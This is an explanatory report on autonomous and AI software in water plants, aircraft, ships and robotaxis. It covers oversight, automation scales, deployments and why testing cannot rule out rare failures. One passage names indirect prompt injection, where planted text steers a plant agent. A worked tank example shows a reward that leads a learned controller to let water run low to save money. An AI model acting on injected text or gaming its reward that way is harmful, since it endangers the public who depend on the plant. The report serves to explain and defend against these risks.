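# AI agents in water utilities, aviation, shipping and road transport: safety and oversight

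## What an AI agent is in plant control and transport

In plant control and transport, an AI agent is software that monitors its surroundings, uses a trained model to choose an action, and carries it out without a person approving each step. A driverless taxi crossing a junction fits this definition, as would a program that sets the speed of a waterworks' pumps using a model trained on past demand. Most software that already acts alone in waterworks, cockpits and engine rooms does not, because engineers wrote every rule by hand.

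Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and traffic signals. Engineers use the term to distinguish these systems from office information technology. Staff can usually correct a wrong entry in an office system the next morning, but a wrong command in OT can open a valve before anyone corrects it.

Fixed control logic is control software in which engineers wrote every rule. A learned controller learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. A language-model agent is an AI agent that uses a large language model, a system trained on text, to choose its actions. The agent can call software tools or send commands.

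### One tank under each kind of software

Suppose a waterworks tank has a floor of 100 square metres and walls 5 metres high. The town draws 100 cubic metres an hour, and a pump adds 200 cubic metres an hour when it runs. The level rises one metre an hour with the pump on and falls at the same rate with it off. The utility wants to keep the level between 2 and 4 metres.

Under fixed control logic, an engineer writes the rule that a pump follows. For example, a pump that fills a tank might start when the water falls below 2 metres, stop when it rises above 4 metres, and otherwise stay as it is. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer near the pump, runs the rule, which is often written in ladder logic, a notation that imitates the wiring diagrams of electrical relays. Anyone who reads the rule can tell what the pump will do at any sensor reading, but the reading may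 not match the actual water level. If the sensor sticks at 3 metres while the pump is running, the pump stays on and the tank overflows.

Now let the price of electricity vary by the hour. Engineers could write more rules, or they could train a controller. In reinforcement learning, as EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes it in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, an agent practises in an environment, receives rewards or penalties for the effects of its actions, and has its parameters adjusted to improve the outcome. For the tank, the environment would be a simulator and the reward might be

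R = −C − λD

where C is the electricity bill, D counts how far and for how long the level strays outside the band (in metre-hours), and λ is the price that the engineers put on one metre-hour. Training searches for a function from level, hour, price and forecast demand to pump speed that makes the expected total of R as large as possible.

The choice of λ can determine whether the controller lets the tank run low to save money. Suppose λ is 10 euros per metre-hour below 2 metres, the tank stands at 2 metres, and an hour of pumping costs 15 euros more now than it will an hour from now. Pumping now and resting afterwards takes the level up to 3 metres and back, with no penalty. Resting now and pumping afterwards takes it down to 1 metre and back. The level is then half a metre short on average for two hours, which adds a penalty of 10 euros. Resting first is still 5 euros cheaper overall, so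 a well-trained controller lets the tank fall to 1 metre. With λ at 20 euros, it would not. This decision isn't written in any line of code, so an auditor has to look for it in the reward, the training data and the controller's behaviour in trials. Even after a good set of trials, it remains uncertain how the controller will behave on a day unlike any in the training data. EASA counts adequate performance on unseen data among the main challenges in gaining confidence in a trained model.

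A language-model agent would start from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "keep the tank between 2 and 4 metres as cheaply as you can". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by Australia's national cyber-security centre (ASD's ACSC) with five agencies from other countries, describes the usual parts of an agent: the language model, external tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The agent would call one tool to read the tank's level and another to read the tariff. It would also open the shift log and find a note that the pump's bearing is running hot, which neither of the other two programs could have used. It would then draw up a plan and send a new target level to the control system.

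That gain brings a risk, because any text the agent reads can now change what the pump does. The text could be a mistaken note or one planted by an attacker, which is known as indirect prompt injection. The agent's behaviour is also less repeatable. CISA, the United States' cyber-security agency, and ASD's ACSC note in joint guidance on AI in OT that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. The PLC, by contrast, does the same thing at 1.9 metres every time, and a learned controller normally does too once its training has stopped.

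A utility could combine the three. The language-model agent proposes a target water level for the day, a learned controller sets pump speeds to meet it, and a float switch with fixed logic cuts the power at 4.5 metres, regardless of the other two systems' commands. How badly such a plant can fail then depends heavily on the float switch.

Official documents classify these kinds of software differently. CISA and ASD's ACSC count ladder logic as a form of AI, though they aim their guidance mainly at machine learning and language models. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), defines an agent as "a human or software" that performs or supervises control actions. A count of "AI" or "agents" in one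 of these sectors therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it used. Decades of good service from ladder logic are also no evidence that a learned controller would run the same pump well.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant using the Purdue model, which sorts its equipment into numbered levels. Level 0 contains the devices that measure or act on the process directly, such as the tank's level sensor, the pump and the valves. Level 1 contains the PLC and other local controllers. Level 2 contains the systems operators use to monitor and control one process, including supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software and control-room displays. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which people use for tasks such as paying bills and reading e-mail.

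Fixed control logic operates mainly at Level 1. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, machine learning typically appears at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the plant. In the agencies' examples, some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. Models at Level 2 check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators, while those at Level 3 predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Most of these systems are not AI agents, because they only predict or advise, and a person or fixed logic still acts. The agencies advise against using language models to make safety decisions in OT.

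In any account of AI in a plant, the path a command can take matters more than the level at which a diagram places the software. A language-model agent on an office computer at Level 4 cannot harm the tank if it can only read exported data. If it also has a login to the SCADA system, it can change the tank's target level two layers down, and the PLC will carry out the change unless someone has written a rule at Level 1 that rejects it.

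### Operating limits and fallbacks

Every automated system has operating limits, the conditions for which engineers designed it and an authority or owner approved it. Road engineers call them the operational design domain. The IMO code uses that phrase for the limits of a single system or function, and "operational envelope" for the ship as a whole. If a ship's automatic navigation goes outside its limits, the ship may still be within its envelope, provided the other systems and the crew can compensate. The code calls this a degraded state.

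A fallback is an action or a second system that should bring the whole system to a safe state when it can no longer stay within its limits. The safe state may be a stop at the roadside for a car, or the last setting for a valve, but it depends on the surroundings. A car that stops on a level crossing is in danger, a ship without power drifts, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Under the IMO code, designers should therefore define fallback states in advance, make the responses testable and, where the risk assessment calls for it, keep more than one independent fallback available.

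Independence is hard to achieve because a single fault or condition can disable several units or backups at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Two level sensors of the same make in the same tank can both ice up on the same night, and a software update can put the same error into every car in a fleet. Under the IMO code, designers should allow for both single failures and foreseeable events that affect more than one system at the same time.

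### Where the person stands

A person can stand in one of three positions towards such software, and the positions differ mainly in who has to notice an error.

Someone who approves each action sees the proposal before it takes effect. Strictly speaking, software that needs this approval is an adviser, and it becomes an AI agent when the owner removes the approval step. Approval suits slow and infrequent actions. The tank's fixed rule switches the pump twelve times a day, and a conscientious operator could check each switch. A learned controller that resets the pump speed every minute makes 1,440 choices a day, too many for an operator to weigh one by one.

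A supervisor lets the software act and steps in when something looks wrong. By then the error has already begun, and the outcome depends on whether the supervisor sees it, understands it and has time left. If the pump fails to stop at 4 metres, the supervisor has an hour before the tank overflows. A driver watching a car drift out of its lane may have a second or two. Under the IMO code, crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions and override them, with "ample time and sufficient information" to take charge. EASA (2026), in a paper for the heads of civil aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerting, override and recovery among the things that make the role workable.

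In remote assistance, a person at a distance advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. For example, the vehicle might send a picture of a lorry blocking the lane, and the assistant might confirm that the way round it is clear. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes. Assembly's *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation* reported that SAE International, the engineering body behind the usual scale of automation for cars, defined the two functions separately in 2021. An assistant who answers only when asked depends on the software to detect when it needs help. If the software misreads a scene with full confidence, it sends no question, and the assistant does not find out about the problem.

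### Scales of automation

For cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). At Levels 1 and 2, the software supports a driver who remains responsible for driving. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated limits. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a safe state without that person, and Level 5 removes the operating limits. The line between Levels 3 and 4 is slightly blurred because the 2021 revision allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people in the vehicle at Level 4. The levels do not measure how much safety equipment a car has, and SAE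 International notes that crash-avoidance features can appear at any level.

EASA's scale covers AI-based systems across aviation, including tools for air traffic control and maintenance. At Level 1 the system assists the human end user, who makes the decisions and performs all the actions. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. Level 3 gives the system full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or no end user involved (3B). The agency's 2026 paper also lists a Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information without a link to a decision. Detailed guidance for Level 3 is still a draft. It appears in the third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June.

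The IMO code for ships describes modes of operation rather than numbered levels. A function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. The mode can change between phases of a voyage, so a ship might navigate autonomously in open water and return to manual steering near port.

| | Cars (SAE) | Aviation (EASA) | Ships (IMO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scale describes | A driving automation feature | One AI-based system, airborne or on the ground | Each function of a ship, phase by phase |
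| What separates the steps | Who drives, and who handles the fallback | Who decides, who acts, who can override | Which agent acts, who supervises it, and from where |
| Does fixed control logic count? | Yes | Certified rule-based software is not the target | Yes |
| Human role at the highest step | No driver | No end user (3B) | A human master with the means to intervene |

The same level number can therefore describe quite different arrangements. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, whereas an EASA Level 3B system has nobody in that role. Conventional certified software that lands an airliner is highly automated but falls outside EASA's scale, which would place a machine-learning tool that only suggests a radio frequency to the pilot at Level 1. When a ship's bridge is empty, either software or an officer ashore may be navigating, and in the second case the software need not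 decide anything. The IMO code requires a master in every mode, but a Level 4 car has no equivalent.

To compare systems across sectors, one has to set aside numbered automation levels and ask which tasks the software does alone, under what conditions, who can stop it and how fast, and what happens when it cannot continue. The IMO code comes closest to this approach. Under the code, the owner is expected to state, for each mode of operation, which functions are autonomous, which human or software agent performs them, who supervises, and where the people involved are located. The Purdue model cannot replace this comparison because it shows where software sits in a plant but not how much authority it has.

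### Kinds of evidence

Deployment records show where a system is used and what it is authorized to do, but not whether it is safe, because a system may run for a long time before it encounters a condition it cannot handle. Crash and incident statistics are better evidence of safety because they give rates in real service, provided that the exposure is large enough and the comparison is fair. For example, it would be unfair to compare a taxi fleet that avoids snow with drivers who have to drive in it.

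Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much testing a claim about rare failures would need, but its conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. In a simulator, researchers can repeatedly burst pipes and falsify sensor readings, which no utility would allow on a live network, but the results apply to the real system only to the extent that the model resembles it. Experiments on human supervisors can isolate causes because the experimenter controls who gets which display or how often the automation fails. However, it is doubtful that volunteers in a one-hour session behave like an operator in the fifth year of quiet night shifts.

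An accident investigation reconstructs in detail how one failure passed through sensors, software and people. Investigations are the best source on how failures happen, but they are poor evidence of how often, because investigators choose cases for their severity. Rules and official guidance record what authorities demand. Other evidence is needed to show whether operators comply and whether compliance prevents accidents.

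An assurance case is the usual way to organize such material. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the tank, the top claim might be that it will not overflow while the town's demand stays within a given range. Simulation could support the claims about the learned controller, and a physical test could support those about the float switch. A claim that an operator would notice a stuck sensor within an hour would need evidence about how operators perform.

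## Where autonomous software already acts, and with what authority

Machine-learning software acts alone far more often on the road than in the other sectors. Thousands of driverless taxis carry passengers in American and Chinese cities, while water utilities mostly use machine learning to advise operators. Aviation has one system with complete authority over an aircraft, but it operates only in an emergency. Autonomous cargo ships are still rare.

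### Water and wastewater

RLTune, launched by the start-up RLCore at the American Water Works Association's 2026 conference, is a commercial counterpart to the learned pump controller in the tank example. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, it sits on top of a plant's existing control system and can independently adjust chemical dosing, pumps and the blowers that push air into the tanks where bacteria break down sewage. It first trains on a year or two of the plant's records, then keeps learning from the sensors while it runs. This makes it harder to approve than a controller whose training has stopped, because it may respond to the same reading differently in March and in June, and trials in March don't fully cover its behavior in June.

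An operator can take manual control at any time. Ganesh Rao, RLCore's chief executive, gave the reason that an operator may know a football game will raise the load on the plant, information the software lacks. But the company sells the software on the grounds that people don't have time to change a dosing rate every five minutes. As with the tank's learned controller, that is too often for an operator to check each change.

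The savings are still a forecast. Rao said a simulation for one new customer, whose power bill is about $250,000 a month, showed savings of 15% or 20%, and that he would be happy with 5%. He expected data from the plant itself within two months.

Three American wastewater plants have tried a more cautious arrangement at full scale, in which software recommends settings and operators make the changes themselves. *WRF 5121 Final Report Overview* (Yang, Johnson, Lesnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the software, which combines machine learning with engineering equations for the treatment process and forecasts the flow into the plant. At the Durham plant, it recommends a daily dose of alum, a chemical that removes phosphorus. At Agua Nueva, it recommends oxygen levels for the treatment tanks twice a day, and at AlexRenew, it recommends three daily settings that even out the incoming load. Operators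 receive the recommendations by e-mail or on a web page. The project kept the software from controlling the plants directly because of cybersecurity concerns, not poor forecasts.

Using the model as an adviser also gives engineers time to discover faulty measurements. At Agua Nueva, the model's ammonia estimates differed from the measurements at one point in the plant, and the team found that sulfide in the incoming sewage was making the measurements too high. A controller that acted directly on those measurements might have pumped in more air than the bacteria needed. Yang and colleagues call the approach promising but leave its costs and benefits to later assessment.

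*Controls — Automating clean water*, from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports measured improvements of 8% to 12% in energy efficiency and waste reduction at a small pilot desalination plant, which pushes salt water through a membrane. The control method accounts for dirty sensors, changes in the source water and equipment outages. The researchers are aiming for an unstaffed plant that could serve a remote community.

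Oak Ridge National Laboratory also works on a pilot at the Orange County Water District in California, a miniature of the district's plant for turning wastewater into drinking water. According to the laboratory's *Digital twin innovation cuts energy costs in water purification*, a digital twin (a software model linked to the running plant) resets the pilot plant's flows at least once an hour as electricity prices change. Its models come from plant data rather than detailed physics, so it is a learned controller in the broad sense. Researchers from the University of California, Irvine, run the pilot and are on hand when something goes wrong, so a utility with two people on a night shift could not count on the same results.

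Suppliers quote larger numbers. *Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, 2026) cites a 30% cut in aeration energy at Cuxhaven in Germany, but the figure comes from a case study by Xylem, which sells water technology. To test the claim, an outsider would need the plant's energy use before and after the reported cut, at comparable loads.

The same article, by an engineering consultant and a manager at an industry forum, describes how far language models have come in this sector. DC Water, the utility in Washington, uses them to summarize suppliers' bids and pick out key terms in procurement documents, but its staff still make the purchases. The article also describes an agent that predicts a surge of sewage and resets the blowers without being asked, as an illustration of what might come. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz would start with human approval of every action and later let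 an agent act within limits, such as changing a chemical dose by up to 10%. Such a limit needs to be measured from a fixed baseline, because ten successive increases of 10% would multiply the dose by about 2.6.

"Agent" also has an older meaning in this field. South Bend, Indiana, installed a sewer control scheme in the early 2010s in which small programs at different sites trade capacity in the main sewer during a storm. The programs move valves without an operator's approval, but engineers wrote the trading rules, so the control logic is fixed.

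### Aircraft

Garmin's Autoland can take over an aircraft completely. Anyone aboard can start it with a button, or it can start itself when the pilot stops interacting with the plane. It then chooses an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control, lands, and tells the passengers how to get out. Garmin counts more than 2,500 aircraft equipped with the system, from piston-engined planes to twin-engined jets, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it was approved for more business jets in 2026. Autoland presumably runs on fixed control logic, because aviation authorities had no settled way to approve a trained model for such a task when it was first certified in May 2020.

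Daleo counts only one real emergency in which Autoland has landed a plane, which SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes. In late December 2025, a Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure, and air traffic control could not reach the crew. Autoland took over and landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The aircraft's owner said the pilots had put on oxygen masks immediately and were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned.

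Autoland had two qualified supervisors the first time it was used, but it would have none when a passenger is alone with an unconscious pilot. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that worked only one time in twenty would have a 5% chance of landing successfully on its first attempt. Confidence in Autoland has to rest on the tests done to certify it.

Airliners carry an older system with much narrower authority, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which also runs on fixed logic. When it detects another aircraft on a converging path, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and the other aircraft's equipment gives the opposite instruction. Pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, though on some Airbus models the autopilot can do it. Delivery drones from companies such as Zipline and Wing have wider freedom. In routine service they fly beyond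 any pilot's sight, with one person on the ground overseeing several at a time. In air traffic management, trained models mostly forecast quantities such as arrival times, and controllers still give the instructions.

### Ships

Autonomous ships "are still in their infancy", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), which credits the Chinese container ship Zhi Fei with the first fully autonomous cargo voyage from end to end. Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian battery-powered container ship, entered service in 2022 with a crew aboard. The Japanese container ship Suzaku also carried a crew on a trial round trip from Tokyo Bay that year, while staff at a shore control centre monitored the voyage and could steer the ship in an emergency.

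Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or radio calls, according to The Maritime Executive. Ships in fog warn one another by horn, and officers often use the radio to settle who will give way. Software that cannot interpret these signals can follow the written collision rules and still miss a warning or message from another ship, so someone aboard or ashore has to listen.

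Before removing the crew, a shipowner needs anchoring and towing equipment that works without them, as well as good navigation software. On an ordinary ship, crew members release the anchor chain by hand and control its speed with a brake. An uncrewed ship that loses its engine near the coast can't drop anchor as a last resort unless the builder has fitted a winch that works remotely or automatically. It also needs a way to take a tow line in heavy seas with no one on deck. The Maritime Executive expects suppliers to spend years working on this equipment.

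### Robotaxis in the United States

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis. The cars choose their own speed and manoeuvres. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. The figure comes from the news site Semafor, whose unnamed sources also described a plan for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

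Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates for the 13 metropolitan regions where the company ran a commercial driverless service on 1 September. Bloomberg estimated more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver, where service had just begun. The regional estimates add up to at least 3,600, which is reasonably consistent with Semafor's total.

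Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data that robotaxi companies report to the California Public Utilities Commission. From July to September 2026, Waymo completed 4.08 million rides in California and drove 33.3 million miles. In September it gave about 51,000 rides a day. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, and it has no passenger to notice that something is wrong. Passengers provide at least a crude check, since Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that they can tell a Waymo to pull over using the app or the cabin screen.

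Operating limits can tighten as well as loosen. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to put them back at the end of July. A fleet's authority may therefore change from month to month even if its size and software stay the same.

Smaller American fleets are harder to count. Engadget reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026, so its fleet was at least that large at the time. Tesla has launched a service with its Cybercab.

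### The people behind the American cars

Waymo's remote workers provide remote assistance in the strict sense, meaning they advise the cars but do not drive them. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Waymo "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task", which covers steering, braking and moment-to-moment decisions. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports the hearing and adds that these workers must hold a licence for a car or van.

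In the California filings, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the quarter at which remote staff helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Based on Bloomberg's estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles, the average car needed this help a little less than once a day.

Spread evenly, that would be about 73 stops an hour across the state. If each took three minutes (a guess, to show the scale), fewer than four assistants would be busy at a time, on average. A small staff can therefore cover a large fleet on an ordinary day. But a single event can cause many cars to need help at once. Waymo's staff had to guide cars during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, for example. The staffing a fleet needs depends on days like that, which don't show up in quarterly averages.

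Tesla gives its remote staff more power. According to a company letter quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, they may take direct control of a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, to move it out of a dangerous position. Even at that speed, a car travels more than two metres in half a second, so a delay in the video link matters. Tesla declined to give the number of takeovers, calling it a trade secret.

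Tesla's letter was a reply to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, the companies set different limits on acceptable delay in the link to a car and refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Markey raised the refusals in a letter to the federal road-safety regulator and took them as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are. California's figures partly address this doubt for Waymo, since a car that drives about 200 miles between assisted stops is doing most of the driving. There is no comparable figure for Tesla, whose remote staff can take over the driving.

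### Chinese fleets, trucks and traffic signals

Pony.ai, one of China's main robotaxi companies, had 2,768 cars at the end of September 2026 and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to a report on its results in the Hong Kong newspaper am730 (*小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*). One of its service areas, in Guangzhou, covers more than 1,000 square kilometres.

The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* calls Baidu's Apollo Go the largest robotaxi service in China, but its size is harder to determine. Baidu (2026) reports 30 cities and about 34 million autonomous kilometres in its third-quarter results, but doesn't give the number of cars. The cities include London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go was still testing. Waymo covered about 54 million kilometres in California alone in the same three months.

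Not all "autonomous" kilometres are driverless. In August, when it announced a service in Dubai, Baidu (2026) reported a total of more than 350 million kilometres, of which more than 240 million were fully driverless. The rest presumably had a safety driver in the car. Baidu and Uber put the number of rides at more than 250,000 a week in autumn 2025.

That figure predates a long interruption in one of Apollo Go's main cities, and a fleet count is of little use without a date because one fault can suspend service across a city. After an outage stopped more than 100 of its cars in Wuhan in March 2026, hundreds left the streets during a safety review, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By 3 August, passengers could again call a car in three of the city's districts, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese news site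 凤凰网.

All these fleets, including Waymo's, use learned software, though companies differ in how much they leave to it. Tesla trains a single neural network on video of human driving to turn camera images into steering commands. Baidu trains Apollo Go partly on simulated roads. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much hand-written logic surrounds the models in any of these cars, and so which actions an engineer could rule out in advance.

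Pony.ai now earns about as much from autonomous trucking as from robotaxis, with third-quarter revenue of 18.0 million dollars and 17.8 million dollars respectively. Revenue doesn't show how much authority the software has, however, because a truck that steers itself can earn the same money whether or not a driver is in the cab.

Adaptive traffic signals have operated autonomously for much longer. Systems such as SCOOT, which British engineers developed in the 1970s, measure traffic with detectors in the road and lengthen or shorten green lights by a few seconds at a time. Engineers wrote the rules for these adjustments and set limits on them. Like the float switch on the tank, separate safety logic at the junction works as a backstop, preventing two conflicting streams from getting a green light together, whatever timing the system sends. The worst result of a bad timing decision is therefore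 a traffic jam, so cities can let the software run all day.

### What the public can find out

California's filings are the most detailed public record of any deployment described here, but the published version omits the number of trips in each census tract. It therefore shows the area Waymo reports on but not where its cars went. For the other fleets, the public depends on company results and press estimates.

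There is less public data on the other sectors. There appears to be no public register of water plants that use learned controllers or of ships that can navigate by themselves, and the count of aircraft with Autoland comes from its manufacturer. A survey of utilities would help, but it would have to ask what their software may change without approval, because people use the term "AI" so loosely.

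| Sector and system | What the software may do alone | Who can step in | Number in use | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water: RLTune | Adjust dosing, pumps and blowers | Plant operator, at any time | No public count | Learned |
| Water: predictive advisers | Nothing; it recommends settings | Operator makes every change | Three full-scale plants (2024) | Learned models plus engineers' equations |
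| Water: Orange County pilot | Reset flows at least hourly | Researchers and plant staff | One pilot plant | Learned from plant data |
| Water: language models at DC Water | Summarize documents | Staff make all decisions | One utility | Language model, without control of equipment |
| Aviation: Autoland | Choose an airport, fly there and land, in an emergency | Pilot, if able | Over 2,500 aircraft; one recorded emergency landing | Presumably fixed logic |
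| Aviation: TCAS | Tell pilots to climb or descend; on some aircraft, the autopilot flies it | Pilots | Standard on airliners | Fixed logic |
| Shipping: Zhi Fei | Navigate a cargo voyage | Crew or shore staff, depending on the mode | One ship | Unclear |
| Road: Waymo | All driving within its operating limits | Remote staff advise; passengers can ask it to pull over | About 4,000 cars (October 2026) | Learned |
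| Road: Tesla | All driving within its operating limits | Remote staff can drive at up to 10 mph; passengers can ask it to pull over | No public count | Learned |
| Road: Pony.ai and Apollo Go | All driving within their operating limits | Company staff at a distance; safety drivers in some cars | Pony.ai 2,768 cars (September 2026); no total for Apollo Go | Learned |
| Road: adaptive signals | Change the length of green lights within limits | Traffic control room | Many cities | Fixed logic |

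## How control errors become harm, and why testing cannot rule out rare ones

A wrong command does no harm until the process responds to it, and the length of that delay determines whether a person can correct the error in time. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, used this delay in *Ironies of Automation* to decide what people can reasonably be asked to do. If shutting the process down is simple and inexpensive, the automation should do it. If the process can be left for several minutes while a person works out what is happening, that person can handle the shutdown. If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

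She also noted that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilized because nobody can shut them down. The four sectors differ greatly in both respects.

### Time to harm and safe states

A car at 50 km/h can reach its safe state, a full stop, in about two seconds and 14 metres on a dry road, assuming hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. But a pedestrian may be just as close, and a remote assistant can do little in two seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. With the longer delay in each direction, the car travels about seven metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply, even if the assistant answers instantly.

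Several robotaxi companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that a car typically pulls over if it cannot reach remote staff in time. This works only if the car can find a safe place to stop without their advice.

Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close a gap of five nautical miles in 20 seconds. An air traffic controller who first notices the conflict at that distance has to understand it, speak to a crew and leave them time to turn, all within those 20 seconds. An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away when it is over an ocean, so every fallback has to keep it flying until it can land.

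Two ships approaching each other at 15 knots each would take ten minutes to cover the same five miles. That gives an officer time to think, but a heavy ship responds slowly and needs open water to turn or slow down. In a narrow channel, there may not be enough room to do either, even with ten minutes' warning.

Of the four sectors, water usually gives staff the most time to correct an error and exposes the most people to its effects. A water plant is also the hardest to stop for long, because homes, hospitals and fire crews need the supply. With the pump off, the tank in the earlier example would drain its three metres of water in three hours. Shutting down a plant to avoid one hazard may create another, because dirty water from the surrounding soil can enter the pipes through leaks once the pressure falls.

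| | Car | Aircraft | Ship | Water plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time from error to harm | Seconds | Seconds in a conflict or near the ground, longer at cruising height | Minutes | Minutes to hours |
| People one error can reach | Those in the car and close to it | Everyone aboard, and sometimes people below | Crew, passengers, other ships, and a coast if cargo spills | Everyone the plant supplies |
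| Chance to reverse the error | Small | Good with height to spare, poor near the ground | Good with sea room | Good until people drink the water |
| Safe state | Stopped, out of traffic | Landed | Anchored, or holding position under power | Still supplying safe water |

The table describes one error in one unit, but a fault in software that thousands of cars share could affect far more people than the table's first column indicates.

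### A dosing fault, minute by minute

Suppose the water in the same tank is 2 metres deep, so the tank holds 200 cubic metres, and the pump exactly matches the town's demand of 100 cubic metres an hour. Water spends two hours in the tank on average. The incoming water normally carries 1 milligram of chlorine per litre (mg/L), and a fault raises this to 10 mg/L. Suppose also that the utility must not supply water with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine, that the tank mixes completely, and that no chlorine decays in it.

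Each minute, 1/120 of the tank's contents leaves and water at 10 mg/L replaces it. The concentration C at the outlet therefore rises at a rate of (10 − C)/120 per minute, which gives

C(t) = 1 + 9(1 − e^(−t/120))

with t in minutes. It passes 4 mg/L when t = 120 × ln 1.5, or after about 49 minutes. An alarm set at 2 mg/L would sound after 14 minutes and leave the operator 35 minutes to act. That is more than a hundred times as long as the 20 seconds in the aircraft example.

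The margin depends on how much water is in the tank. At 4 metres the outlet would take 97 minutes to pass the limit, and at 1 metre only 24. The learned controller described earlier let the tank fall to 1 metre to save 5 euros. This would also have halved the time available to catch a dosing fault, a risk that the people who set its reward might not have considered if they weren't thinking about chlorine.

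If the water moved through the tank without mixing, the concentration at the outlet would stay at a normal 1 mg/L for two hours and then jump to 10 mg/L. A sensor there would give no early warning, so the operator would need one at the inlet.

Chlorine levels take time to fall after the operator corrects the dose. If the operator restores the normal dose when the concentration at the outlet passes 4 mg/L, it takes another 132 minutes to fall to 2 mg/L. Stopping the chlorine shortens this to 83 minutes, but the operator then has to remember to restart it before the town receives water with no disinfectant. Meanwhile, the over-dosed water that has already left the outlet flows toward people's taps.

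A fixed rule at the dosing pump could prevent all this. If the rule caps the incoming concentration at 3 mg/L, the outlet can never exceed 3 mg/L, whatever a learned controller or a language-model agent requests. Chlorine suits such a rule because a single number separates safe from unsafe doses. Engineers cannot write such a simple rule for a car at a busy junction, so the safety case for tasks like that depends much more on showing that the software rarely fails.

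### How much failure-free service proves

Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving T miles without one is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs a T so long that a system failing at rate r would get through it unscathed only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

The 95% means that the test would wrongly pass a system of that quality one time in twenty, not that a particular car has a 95% chance of being safe. The calculation does not depend on how the software works, so it applies equally to fixed control logic, a learned controller and a language-model agent.

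In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied an equivalent formula to road deaths. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

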